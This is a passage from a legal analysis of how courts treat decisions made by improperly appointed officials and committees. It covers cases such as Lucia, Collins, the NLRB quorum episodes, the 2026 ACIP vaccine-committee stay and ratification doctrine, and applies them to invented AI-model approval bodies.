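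On the other side, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* took no position on whether the appointments were valid. The Chamber, a business federation that often sues regulators, argued that a challenger who wins must get a useful remedy. It said the doctrine covers technical mistakes, and that the Supreme Court had never used it to deny relief to someone who challenged a constitutional defect in time. The plaintiffs in *Buckley* had been worried about future rulings, so they got everything they asked for. The Chamber argued that if winning brings no benefit, few people will bring challenges, and Congress and the President will have less reason to obey the rules. The government could correct the appointments and start again, although a new board might not make the same choices.

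The government had the better argument from history. The Supreme Court said in *Norton* that the doctrine covers an unconstitutional method of appointment to a lawful office, so it cannot be confined to clerical errors. But in *Ryder* the Court had already accepted the Chamber's argument about incentives. *Ryder* is also difficult to reconcile with *Buckley*. An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls *Ryder*'s explanation of *Buckley* unconvincing.

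Courts could compromise by giving relief only to the person who objected in time. This works for a prisoner, who can have a new hearing without affecting anyone else's case, but not for a bankruptcy, because a court cannot dismiss the proceedings for one creditor and continue them for the others. Approval of an AI model raises the same difficulty, since a regulator cannot easily withdraw the model from the market for one objector and leave it there for everyone else.

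In June 2020 the Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit on the appointments. It held that the board's members had primarily local duties, so they were not "Officers of the United States" and the Appointments Clause did not govern their selection. Because it found no defect in the appointments, the Court did not decide whether a court may use the de facto officer doctrine to let the past acts of an unconstitutionally appointed executive official stand against someone who challenged them in time.

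### What the official knew

Under *Carroll*, whether an official's acts stand depends on what the public knew about the defect, while under English law it also depends on what the judge knew. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003), a circuit judge had tried a High Court claim without authorization to sit as a High Court judge. The Court of Appeal upheld his judgment because he believed that he had the authority and neither knew nor ought to have known that he lacked it. If he had known, or had shut his eyes to the obvious, he would have been a usurper, and his judgment would not have stood even if everyone else in the courtroom honestly believed he had the authority.

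This gives officials a reason to check their own authority and to speak up when something is wrong. But the public can lose a decision they relied on because of something only the judge knew. That seems acceptable for one lawsuit, which another judge can rehear, but harsher for an approval that thousands of hospitals depend on.

The consultant in the invented case might fail the English test. He knew about his contract, and although he may not have known that the bylaws barred him from counting as independent, a court might well find that he ought to have known. However, *Coppard* concerned a judge, and company committees have their own law, so the test may not apply to him.

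### Two invented AI regulators

Suppose Congress creates a Model Safety Office that must approve models before developers can release them. The statute requires the Senate to confirm the director, but the commerce secretary installs one without Senate confirmation. Over the next year, she approves 30 models and refuses two. A court then rules that her appointment was invalid.

She meets all four conditions. Congress created the office, she ran it openly, a senior official appointed her, and developers and their customers relied on her decisions. A hospital using one of the 30 models could therefore expect the model's approval to stand, and a rival developer that first complained a year later would probably fail. A refused developer would have a much better case if it had objected to her appointment before she decided, because its case would closely resemble Ryder. The hardest case would be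 a prompt challenge to an approval by a patients' group with a right to sue, which is close to the question the Supreme Court left open in the Puerto Rico litigation.

Officials without Senate confirmation often run federal agencies. Nicolas, in *Modern Vacancies, Ancient Remedy*, counts 147 acting cabinet secretaries and 171 confirmed ones between 1981 and 2020. Most such service is lawful, but the Vacancies Act, the statute that governs it, denies legal effect to some acts of people who serve in violation of it. Congress could write a similar provision for an AI regulator, and the 30 approvals might then be invalid despite the doctrine.

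Suppose instead that no statute creates a regulator, and the commerce secretary sets up a Frontier Certification Board by memorandum and announces that developers need its approval. The board hires excellent scientists and certifies the same 30 models. Developers rely on the certificates just as much, but the board fails the first condition. Under *Norton* its certificates are void, however good the testing behind them. Executive Order 14409 would not change this, because the scheme it created is voluntary.

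If no law required approval, developers could keep offering the models, but they could not use the certificates as a legal defense. Their lawyers might argue that the board was only advising the secretary, who holds a legally established office and signed each certificate. That argument would work only if Congress had given the secretary power to approve models, because without that power even a properly appointed secretary could not have issued a valid certificate.

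## Who can challenge a defective decision, and what a court orders

When someone challenges a flaw in an official's appointment, a US federal court also considers whether the challenger has suffered an injury, whether they objected in time, whether the defect affected the result, and what order would repair the harm. A flaw alone is not enough to make the court examine the appointment, and a challenger who is right about the flaw can still lose on any of these points.

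### A new hearing before a different judge

Raymond Lucia got past all four. He marketed a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, charged him with misleading clients in his slideshows. The SEC assigned the case to Cameron Elliot, one of its five administrative law judges, who hear cases inside an agency. Elliot ruled against Lucia, imposed $300,000 in penalties and barred him from the investment industry for life.

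That gave Lucia *standing*, the right to bring a case. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a challenger needs a concrete, actual or imminent injury that the challenged act causes and that a court order would probably repair.

Lucia argued that Elliot had no constitutional authority to judge him, because SEC staff had chosen Elliot and the Appointments Clause does not let staff appoint an officer. The Commission could have appointed Elliot itself but had left the choice to its staff. It replied that the clause did not apply because its judges were employees rather than officers.

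In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for Lucia, holding that the Commission's administrative law judges were officers. They had a continuing position established by law and exercised significant authority, such as taking testimony and ruling on evidence. If the Commission chose not to review one of their decisions, that decision became the Commission's own. If a reviewer at an AI regulator issued approvals that took effect unless the director stepped in, that reviewer might also count as an officer, in which case staff could not make the appointment.

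The Court ordered a new hearing before someone other than Elliot, even if the Commission had by then appointed him properly. He had already heard and decided the case, so the Court did not expect him to treat it as new. Three justices disagreed with this part. Justice Breyer wrote that the reversal implied no criticism of Elliot, and trial judges often rehear cases after an appeals court reverses them.

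The majority's rule could cause difficulty for a regulator with few experts. A federal regulator that had refused a developer after a formal hearing might have to find a second specialist, whereas the weapons specialist in the earlier example could vote again once the company's board had appointed her properly.

### Objecting in time

Lucia first raised the problem after Elliot had ruled, but the Court still treated his challenge as timely. The law professor Bernard Bell notes in *Remedying Appointment Clause Violations* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that an older case, *Glidden v. Zdanok* (1962), suggests a challenger should object "at the earliest practicable moment".

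People can sometimes challenge an appointment late in a case. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), people denied Social Security benefits first challenged their administrative law judges' appointments in federal court. The government argued that they should have objected at their hearings, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, Courthouse News reported. The judges at those hearings could not have corrected their own appointments anyway.

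Bell would be stricter with people who know about a possible defect early. In a decision he criticizes, a judge dismissed the classified-documents case against Donald Trump because of how the Attorney General had appointed the special counsel, Jack Smith. Smith took office in November 2022, and Trump moved to dismiss in February 2024. Bell argues that the known target of an investigation should object as soon as the prosecutor takes office, while the government can still fix the problem and before witnesses decide whether to cooperate.

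A developer could face the same argument if it knew that a regulator's director lacked Senate confirmation but waited to see whether she approved its model before complaining. Outsiders have a better excuse for objecting late if they could not have known about the defect. In the invented committee case, nobody outside could have objected to the consultant's contract in March, because the consultant had not disclosed it.

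### Whether the defect affected the result

Lucia did not have to show that a properly appointed judge would have ruled differently. The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support the US mortgage market, faced a harder task. In 2012 the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, agreed to give the Treasury nearly all the companies' profits. The shareholders sued, arguing that the agency's director was unconstitutionally independent because a statute let the President dismiss the director only for cause.

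In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the restriction on the President's power to dismiss the agency's director was unconstitutional, but refused to cancel the 2012 deal. An acting director had signed the deal, and the President could dismiss an acting director at will, so the restriction had not affected its adoption. Later directors continued the deal while the restriction did protect them, but they had been validly appointed, so the Court saw no reason to treat their acts as void.

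According to SCOTUSblog, the shareholders could still get some relief if they proved that the restriction had harmed them, and the Court sent that question back to the lower courts. A law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*, gives the example of a President who disapproved of the deal and said he would have dismissed the director if the law had let him.

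Courts can sensibly treat the two defects differently because an official without a valid appointment never received the power to decide, while an official whom the President cannot easily dismiss has that power but too little supervision. Still, Presidents seldom announce whom they would have dismissed under a different statute, so most challengers will win the constitutional argument but get no remedy. That result is hard to reconcile with the Court's concern for challengers' incentives in *Ryder*.

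Challengers may do better if they sue before the agency has decided anything. In *Three Views of the Administrative State*, Nielson (2021) writes that challengers must prove harm "at least" when their claims concern past acts. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld orders that halted labor cases against several employers, including SpaceX, because the law limits the President's power to remove the officials in charge. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of unions, argued in a Supreme Court petition that every other appeals court to consider the question requires proof of harm for future acts too.

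When a prosecutor was wrongly appointed, courts have looked at how much that person did in the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) compares several recent cases. In November 2025 a judge dismissed charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, because the appointment of the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, was invalid. Halligan alone had presented both cases to a grand jury and signed the charges. The judge presumed that this had harmed the defendants, so they did not have to prove it. The government planned to appeal.

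In a New Jersey case, a prosecutor who was serving unlawfully had signed the charges but played no part in the investigation or the grand jury proceedings. The court disregarded the signature, removed the prosecutor from the case and let it continue.

Under that approach, an AI regulator's approval could survive if an invalidly appointed director had only countersigned the work of a valid panel. It would be much less likely to survive if she had chosen the tests, judged the results and approved the model alone.

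### What *Trump v. Slaughter* left undecided

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and he cited none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions.

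The decision did not cancel ninety years of FTC orders. Slaughter sued to get her job back, and no company in the case asked the Court to undo an order against it. The majority did not discuss whether the commission's past acts were valid. Under *Collins*, those acts probably stand unless a challenger can prove that the removal restriction caused harm, because the commissioners were validly appointed.

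*Slaughter* may matter more for the membership of future regulators. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that a President can get around a rule requiring members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and could even reduce a commission to a lone chair. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a quorum requirement as one way Congress could respond. But a President could then stop an AI regulator from acting by firing enough members to leave it without a quorum. New models would have to wait if the law required approval before release, but if the regulator could only intervene against dangerous models, developers could release them unchecked.

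### When hundreds of decisions are in doubt

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions, has twice continued to decide cases without enough lawful members. It has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007, with its membership about to fall to two, the Board delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three left within days. The other two decided nearly 600 cases over the next 27 months, reasoning that two members were a quorum of the three-member group.

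The Supreme Court rejected that theory by five votes to four in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), holding that a group exercising the Board's full powers must keep at least three members. Fewer than 100 of the cases were still before the courts. The Board, which had new members by then, asked the courts to return them and assigned them to three-member panels that included the two original members. Unlike Elliot in Lucia's case, those two had always held valid appointments, and their earlier decisions were defective only because they had no third member.

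The second episode began in January 2012, when President Obama appointed three Board members without Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets a President fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate was holding brief sessions every few days. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Court unanimously held that a three-day break was too short to count. The Board had therefore lacked a quorum until August 2013, which put more than 400 published decisions in doubt. The company that brought the case escaped the order against it. When courts sent cases back, a Board with confirmed members reconsidered them and often announced that it agreed with the earlier decision.

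In both episodes, the Board reheard far fewer cases than the rulings had put in doubt. Many employers and unions had already complied, settled or given up, and had little to gain from starting again. This weakens the argument that courts need the de facto officer doctrine to prevent chaos. The episodes are less reassuring about the quality of the second decisions, because members who agreed with a colleague's earlier opinion may have thought hard about it or may have agreed quickly to clear a backlog.

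### When Congress chooses the remedy

Congress can take some of this choice away from judges, as it did for acting officials in the Vacancies Act of 1998. Posts that require Senate confirmation are empty 15% to 25% of the time, according to studies that Nicolas cites. If someone performs the duties of such a post in violation of the act, certain decisions have "no force or effect", and nobody may ratify them.

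The rule covers only duties that a statute or regulation assigns to that officer alone. Suppose the invented Model Safety Office falls under the act, and someone serves unlawfully as its acting director. If the law requires the director to approve every model personally, the acting director's approvals have no effect. But the rule probably does not apply if the director may delegate approvals to a deputy, as most agency heads may do with most of their work.

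The act also exempts a few posts, including the labor board's general counsel. In a case where someone had held that post unlawfully, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, assumed his acts were voidable. It still cancelled the order under review because the employer had objected in time.

### Leaving a flawed decision in force

A court can also find a decision unlawful but leave it in force while the agency repairs it, which lawyers call *remand without vacatur*. The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which a uranium processor challenged the annual fees its regulator charged. The D.C. Circuit found that the regulator had not properly explained why it exempted nonprofit educational institutions but not companies like Allied-Signal.

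Under the test, a court weighs how serious the flaw is, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly. It also weighs how much disruption it would cause by cancelling a decision that the agency may soon make again. In *Allied-Signal*, the regulator had a fair chance of finding a good explanation for its decision, and a cancellation would have forced it to refund fees that it might never recover, so the court left the fees in place.

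Critics object that federal law directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, with no stated exception. The test also suits bad reasoning better than missing authority, because an agency can fix its reasoning by writing a better explanation, but that cannot give an official authority she lacked. In *Lucia*, the Court did not weigh disruption.

Bell argues that judges should keep some discretion when the official is not a judge. He notes that federal prosecutors must live within 25 miles of their district, and asks whether every conviction won by one who lives 35 miles away should be overturned. That seems absurd, which suggests that some appointment defects are too trivial to justify cancelling any decisions. Bell also points to *Buckley v. Valeo*, in which the Supreme Court delayed part of its judgment for 30 days so that Congress could reconstitute the election commission.

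Under the *Allied-Signal* test, a court weighs the disruption from cancelling an AI approval, such as hospitals losing software they depend on. This is a weakness if the model is dangerous, because leaving the approval in force also does harm every day. A judge can consider that harm under the first part of the test, as doubt about whether the agency chose correctly, but it is easier to count the hospitals than to estimate the danger. A firm deadline for a new decision, as in *Buckley*, would at least limit how long patients bear the risk.

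### Who has a reason to sue over a safety approval

A developer whose model a regulator has refused can easily show an injury, because it is losing sales. It also has lawyers and a strong motive to study the director's appointment papers. A developer whose model the same director has approved may know just as much about the defect, but it would lose its own approval if it sued and won.

A rival could sue over lost business, but it would risk its own approvals, which may also be invalid if the director's appointment was invalid.

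Members of the public have a motive to challenge a defective decision but may lack standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the US drug regulator's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and the injuries they predicted were too speculative. The Court also rejected the argument that someone must be able to sue, and said that if nobody has a sufficient injury, the matter is for Congress and the President.

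A risk of future harm can count as an injury, but the D.C. Circuit has required both a substantial increase in the risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. Catastrophic risks from AI do not fit this test well. Suppose a model raises each American's yearly chance of dying in an engineered epidemic from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. In a country of 340 million people, that doubling adds 3,400 expected deaths a year. But each plaintiff can show only a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of dying, which a judge could easily find too small.

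People whom the model has already injured have standing, but they mostly want compensation, which cancelling the approval would not provide. Hospitals and patients who use the model are better placed to show a direct risk to themselves. The suspension of the federal vaccine committee's votes shows that a challenge on safety grounds can succeed. But courts will hear challenges to wrongful refusals far more often than to wrongful approvals, which gives a regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to grant approval.

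## A vaccine committee whose votes a court suspended

In March 2026 a federal judge suspended several US vaccine recommendations because the committee that made them probably lacked the expertise the law required. The case, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, is the closest recent parallel to a badly composed committee's sign-off on an AI system. Both involve experts forecasting public harm and raise the question of what happens to a forecast when the wrong people made it.

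### What the committee does

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, or ACIP, has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. Working groups study the evidence, and the committee then debates it and votes in public. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, can adopt, change or reject the committee's recommendations.

Congress requires private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to cover the vaccines ACIP recommends, as the government lawyers Woodward and Zorn explain in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). ACIP also decides which vaccines a federal program buys for children, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

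### New members and new advice

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He named the first replacements two days later and added more in September and January.

The new committee changed the official advice at three meetings. In June 2025 it voted for flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. In September it stopped recommending COVID vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted eight to three to let parents decide about hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, if the mother tests negative for the virus. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026), the 1991 advice to vaccinate every newborn cut childhood hepatitis B cases from 16,000 a year to fewer than 20.

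On 5 January 2026 the acting CDC director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving ACIP. The case therefore concerns a decision that bypassed the committee as well as the committee's poor composition.

### The order of 16 March 2026

The Academy and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and expanded their lawsuit as the advice changed. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Boston stayed the January schedule, the new committee's votes and the appointments of thirteen of its fifteen members. Kennedy had appointed the other two after the groups asked for the stay, so Murphy assumed their qualifications were adequate without examining them.

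The order is preliminary. Murphy found that the groups would probably win, and that without a stay they would probably suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The harm was mostly financial. Doctors were spending unpaid time discussing the new advice with patients, and their organizations were spending money on guidance for members. Neither could recover these costs from the government. Murphy called irreparable harm a close question. The main case was still unresolved in July, when the government asked him to pause it during its appeal. According to *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over what evidence should go before the court.

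The January schedule was the easier part of the case. Several statutes tie insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations, and Murphy reasoned that these references would be pointless if the CDC director could rewrite the schedule without consulting the committee. The government's lawyer argued that courts could not review the schedule at all, even if the CDC told people that measles was good for them, but Murphy disagreed. The government accepted that a stay was the right remedy if the January change was unlawful.

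### Expertise, balance and procedure

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the membership of a committee like ACIP to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it performs. Murphy interpreted that requirement using ACIP's charter, which calls for members with expertise in vaccines or immunization.

He counted at most six members with meaningful experience in vaccines, including the two he had assumed were qualified. Six others appeared to have no relevant expertise, among them a psychiatrist, a heart specialist and an emergency doctor. Three more had some relevant experience, but too little in his view. One of these three was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Another had worked on the technology behind mRNA vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s.

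Murphy accepted that many of these people were experts in their own fields, but he reasoned that a committee of people who are not vaccine experts cannot represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts. He therefore did not have to decide whether the members were too hostile to vaccines, as the medical groups alleged, which is harder for a judge to assess than whether their qualifications fit the committee's charter.

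Even so, Murphy had to decide how much experience makes someone an expert, and the government had given him little evidence beyond short biographies from ACIP's website. He acknowledged that fuller evidence might show that the members had more relevant experience.

Appointments to the committee had traditionally taken about two years. The CDC invited nominations widely, candidates submitted references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. Kennedy's first appointments took less than four months even by the most generous estimate, and the government did not publish the usual call for nominations. Murphy treated the skipped steps as strong evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance. Separately, he found the appointments probably unlawful because the government had never explained why it departed from its own procedures.

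### From defective appointments to suspended votes

The medical groups wanted Murphy to ban the committee from meeting. The government argued that he should suspend only enough members to restore the balance. He rejected both requests. He reasoned that choosing which members to suspend would mean designing the committee himself, and that a ban would assume the government could not assemble a lawful one.

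Instead, the judge held that the whole appointment process was "tainted" and stayed all thirteen appointments. Four members whose qualifications he had found no fault with therefore lost their seats too. This was harsh on them, but the alternative would have given a judge more control over the committee's membership.

The judge gave much less reasoning for staying the votes. He stayed them because the committee that cast them probably violated the act, and because they had legal effects that a stay could suspend. He did not decide whether the votes were scientifically wrong or whether a balanced committee would have voted differently. He also did not mention the de facto officer doctrine, which might have protected the votes. The government had not addressed whether the votes should be stayed, so he had no opposing argument to answer. Lawyers who want to cancel an AI approval because of a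 committee's membership can cite the result, but the order gives them little reasoning to rely on.

The order is also unclear about which votes it covers. The medical groups challenged three, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) describes the order as suspending those three. But the order suspends "all votes" of the suspended committee. In September 2025 the committee had also voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change* (2025). Nobody had challenged that vote, but the wording seems to cover it. A court that suspends a safety committee's decisions should list them so that hospitals know which safeguards still apply.

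### The government's case

The government filed its *Defendants Notice of Appeal* (2026) on 29 April. It appealed only against the stay of the appointments, not against the stays of the votes and the January schedule.

It objected first to the practical effect, which was that ACIP, with two active members, had no quorum and could not add, change or withdraw a recommendation for any vaccine. Woodward and Zorn warned in June that a new mRNA flu vaccine might soon be licensed, just before the winter season, with no committee able to recommend it.

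The government also argued that Murphy had no authority to suspend the appointments. Federal law lets courts review an agency's final actions, and the government said that appointing someone to an advisory committee is not one. It argued that an appointment harms nobody until the committee votes and the CDC director adopts the result. The medical groups had helped this argument by telling Murphy that ACIP's recommendations take effect only after adoption. They said so to show that ACIP was still an advisory committee and therefore subject to the balance rule.

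In their *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2026), Woodward and Zorn added that the statute Murphy used lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an action, which they said makes little sense for appointments completed months earlier. They also argued that suspending the votes already gave the medical groups everything they needed.

That last argument does not address future votes. ACIP was due to meet two days after Murphy ruled, and its published agenda allowed for more votes. The government answers that the groups could challenge each new recommendation once the CDC adopted it. This would leave ACIP's work intact, but each change would affect doctors and patients until a court ruled on it.

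The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that Kennedy was free to appoint a balanced committee, and pointed out that the government had not tried to defend the balance of the current one. The order supports the first point because it does not prohibit new appointments. The government cited an interview in which a lawyer for the medical groups said that if more appointments followed, "you can rest assured that we will act," which it took to mean that any new committee would end up in court. But the threat of a lawsuit did not bar Kennedy from making appointments, and well-qualified members chosen through the usual process would have been much harder to challenge. In November the health department was still accepting nominations, with a deadline of 31 December.

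### The appeal hearing

Three First Circuit judges heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. The government's legal arguments seem to have had some effect. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorized or justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). He also found it hard to tell which harm the order was meant to prevent. Andrew Pincus, representing the medical groups, replied that the order provided important protection for public health.

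The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decisions, but Barron's doubts were about the weakest part of the order. If the government wins, the thirteen members could return, but the stays of their past votes and of the January schedule would remain. An appeals ruling might therefore do little to clarify when a court may suspend a defective committee's decisions, the question that matters most for AI approvals.

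### Applying the case to AI

The balance rule covers committees that advise federal agencies, so it would not apply to a developer's own safety committee. It would apply to a federal panel advising on AI releases unless Congress exempted the panel, as it did with a task force that recommends medical screening and other preventive care.

The larger difference is that when Murphy suspended the votes and the January schedule, older advice took their place and the vaccines stayed on the market. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families says the childhood schedule of June 2024 came back into effect. Murphy could reasonably conclude that even if the government eventually won, returning to its earlier approach for a while would do it little harm.

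A first approval of an AI model doesn't replace any earlier advice, so if a court stayed the March approval in the invented case, the developer would have to withdraw a product already in use. If it still ran an older approved model, it could move customers back to that one, although some of their software might stop working properly.

The vaccine case is a better guide to decisions that loosen a safeguard on a model already in use. Suppose a valid committee approved a model on condition that a doctor check its output in hospitals, and a badly composed committee later dropped the condition. A court could restore the doctor's check by suspending the later vote, and no one would lose access to the model. Something very similar happened with hepatitis B.

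The advice a court restores is not always safer or better founded than the advice it suspends. The stay suspended the thimerosal vote, which supporters saw as a precaution. In May 2025, before he replaced the committee, Kennedy had ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women. Murphy did not suspend that directive, because it was either not a final decision or had probably been overtaken by later ones. At a hearing in December 2025, he had noted that canceling the new committee's votes might bring back guidance the medical groups also opposed. A court considering an AI rollback would need to check which version of the safeguards it was restoring and who had approved that version.

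Suspending the votes may also not restore confidence in the advice. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease researcher, said the ruling would not "put the genie back in the bottle," CIDRAP reported in *Federal judge blocks Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy* (2026).

Suspending the members as well as their votes has seriously disrupted vaccine recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration recently approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped, Stobbe reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026). Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference that the missing advice included guidance on an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, according to IDSA Reporter. Medical societies have tried to provide the missing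 advice for more than a year, as The Cancer Letter noted in *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026), but their recommendations do not have the same legal effect on insurance.

An AI safety committee without a quorum would similarly be unable to order new safeguards or withdraw the model if users discovered a new danger. A court could reduce that risk by suspending the defective decision and setting a short deadline for new appointments, or by naming a valid body to handle emergencies in the meantime.

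The government can also change the committee's job. Walensky described a new charter from June 2026 that narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines. A developer that lost a case over its safety committee could likewise amend its bylaws to require fewer independent members or give the committee less to decide. The next vote would then comply with the rules even if the members knew no more about the model's dangers than before.

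## Ratification: when a valid body adopts an invalid decision

A developer that discovers a defect in its safety committee will want to fix the committee's approval of a model without withdrawing the model. It can try ratification, in which a valid body adopts the old decision as its own.

Ratification comes from agency law, the law on acting for someone else. If an office assistant signs a contract to buy a van without permission, her employer isn't bound by it. But if he then tells the seller that the deal stands, the law treats the contract as binding from the day she signed.

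Unlike ratification, a re-decision takes effect only from the date it is made. In the invented case, if a new committee ratifies the March approval in October, the model counts as approved since March. If the committee instead reviews the model again and approves it, the approval starts in October, and the developer has run an unapproved model for seven months. A hospital whose contract promised an approved model might have a claim for those months.

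Under ordinary agency rules, a ratifier must also accept the whole decision. If the March approval required a doctor to check the model's output, the October committee cannot ratify the approval without that requirement. It would need a re-decision to remove it.

Because ratification validates a decision retroactively, judges attach conditions to it. The ratifier must have the power to make the decision now and must have had it at the time of the original act. The ratifier must also know the material facts and make their own considered judgment.

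### Power at both dates

The leading case on timing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). An appeals court had held that the commission's composition was unconstitutional because representatives of the House and Senate sat on it as nonvoting members. The commission asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, filing two days before the 90-day deadline for seeking review. But it needed permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, and he gave it only in May 1994, more than 120 days after the deadline.

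The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to one. The Solicitor General could not have filed a request himself in May, so he could not ratify someone else's. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the Solicitor General could otherwise extend a deadline set by Congress whenever he liked. Justice Stevens dissented, but only because he thought the commission had never needed permission.

Delay also hurt the FEC in its lawsuit against the National Republican Senatorial Committee. A court dismissed that suit in November 1993 because of the ruling on the FEC's composition, then reopened it in 1994. In 1995 both sides accepted that the committee had broken the law, but the FEC could not collect civil penalties because the court had ruled that the five-year time limit had expired.

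The timing rule also requires power at the date of the original act, which causes trouble when the defect lay in the decision-making body itself. If a board had no quorum in March, its members could not have authorized anything then, so a strict reading of the rule would stop them from ratifying later. Courts have mostly avoided that result by treating the board as a continuing institution and asking whether it has the power now.

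### How much fresh thought a ratifier needs

Smith (2016), in *Advanced Disposal Services East, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, considered how closely a ratifier must look at the old decision. The labor board had appointed a regional director, Dennis Walsh, while it lacked a quorum. In April 2014 he ran an election at a waste company, where workers voted 60 to 58 to join a union. In July a properly constituted board approved his appointment again, and Walsh then ratified "any and all actions taken by me or on my behalf" without mentioning the election.

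The company called this a rubber stamp. Judge Smith, writing for the Third Circuit, agreed that a ratifier must make a "detached and considered judgment" and described Walsh's statement as a "barebones, blanket affirmation". Smith still accepted it, because Walsh knew what he had done and later filed a complaint that treated the union's victory as valid. Courts also presume that officials do their jobs properly unless a challenger presents evidence that they didn't, and the company had none.

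That presumption makes the condition hard to enforce. Outsiders rarely know how long an official spent thinking, and an official who writes little leaves a challenger with little to dispute. Walsh was also ratifying his own work, so he had as much reason to stand by his earlier decision as the first judge in Lucia's case did.

Smith relied partly on *Doolin*, a case about a bank regulator. An improperly appointed acting director had brought charges against a bank. His successor never said he was ratifying them, but he heard the case and issued a written decision against the bank. The D.C. Circuit treated that decision as ratifying the charges. The decision is better evidence of independent thought than Walsh's statement, because anyone could read the successor's reasons.

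Whether routine approval counts as ratification is a harder question. In a dispute over catch limits for greater amberjack, the Fifth Circuit (2024) asked whether a federal official had ratified a regional council's actions simply by reviewing and approving the final rule. If that is enough, a company board that accepts its safety committee's report might ratify a defective vote without knowing it was defective.

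*Wille v. Lutnick* (Richardson, 2025) is the fullest recent treatment of ratification. In 2021 a federal agency banned people from coming within 50 yards of Hawaii's spinner dolphins. A boat captain, a dolphin guide and a psychotherapist who used dolphin encounters in her practice sued, arguing that Samuel Rauch, the official who signed the rule, had no constitutional power to issue it. Richard Spinrad, the Senate-confirmed head of the parent agency, then ratified the rule, declaring that he had "independently evaluated" it and that it "was and remains necessary".

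The Fourth Circuit upheld the ratification, although it came after the lawsuit began. Judge Richardson reasoned that the plaintiffs objected only to who had issued the rule, and that Spinrad had fixed that. The plaintiffs had also received the public comment period that the law required. But the result does little for the incentive to sue that the Supreme Court wanted to protect in *Ryder*, because the plaintiffs may have been right about Rauch and still gained only Spinrad's approval of the same rule.

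Richardson added a limit that is important for safety decisions. Spinrad could ratify only acts he could have delegated to Rauch, which meant "ministerial" acts that needed no independent discretion. Signing a rule for publication qualified, but deciding whether dolphins need a 50-yard zone presumably would not.

### What the Health Secretary ratified in *Braidwood*

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer experts. Most private insurers must cover the services it recommends at no charge to patients. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV infection and argued that the Senate should have confirmed the task force's members.

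The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the members were inferior officers, because the Health Secretary could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. The Secretary could therefore appoint them without Senate confirmation. But for more than ten years a subordinate had made the appointments. In 2023, after the lawsuit had exposed the problem, Xavier Becerra, Kennedy's predecessor, ratified the earlier appointments and reappointed the members himself. The Court held that the delay did not affect whether the members were properly appointed.

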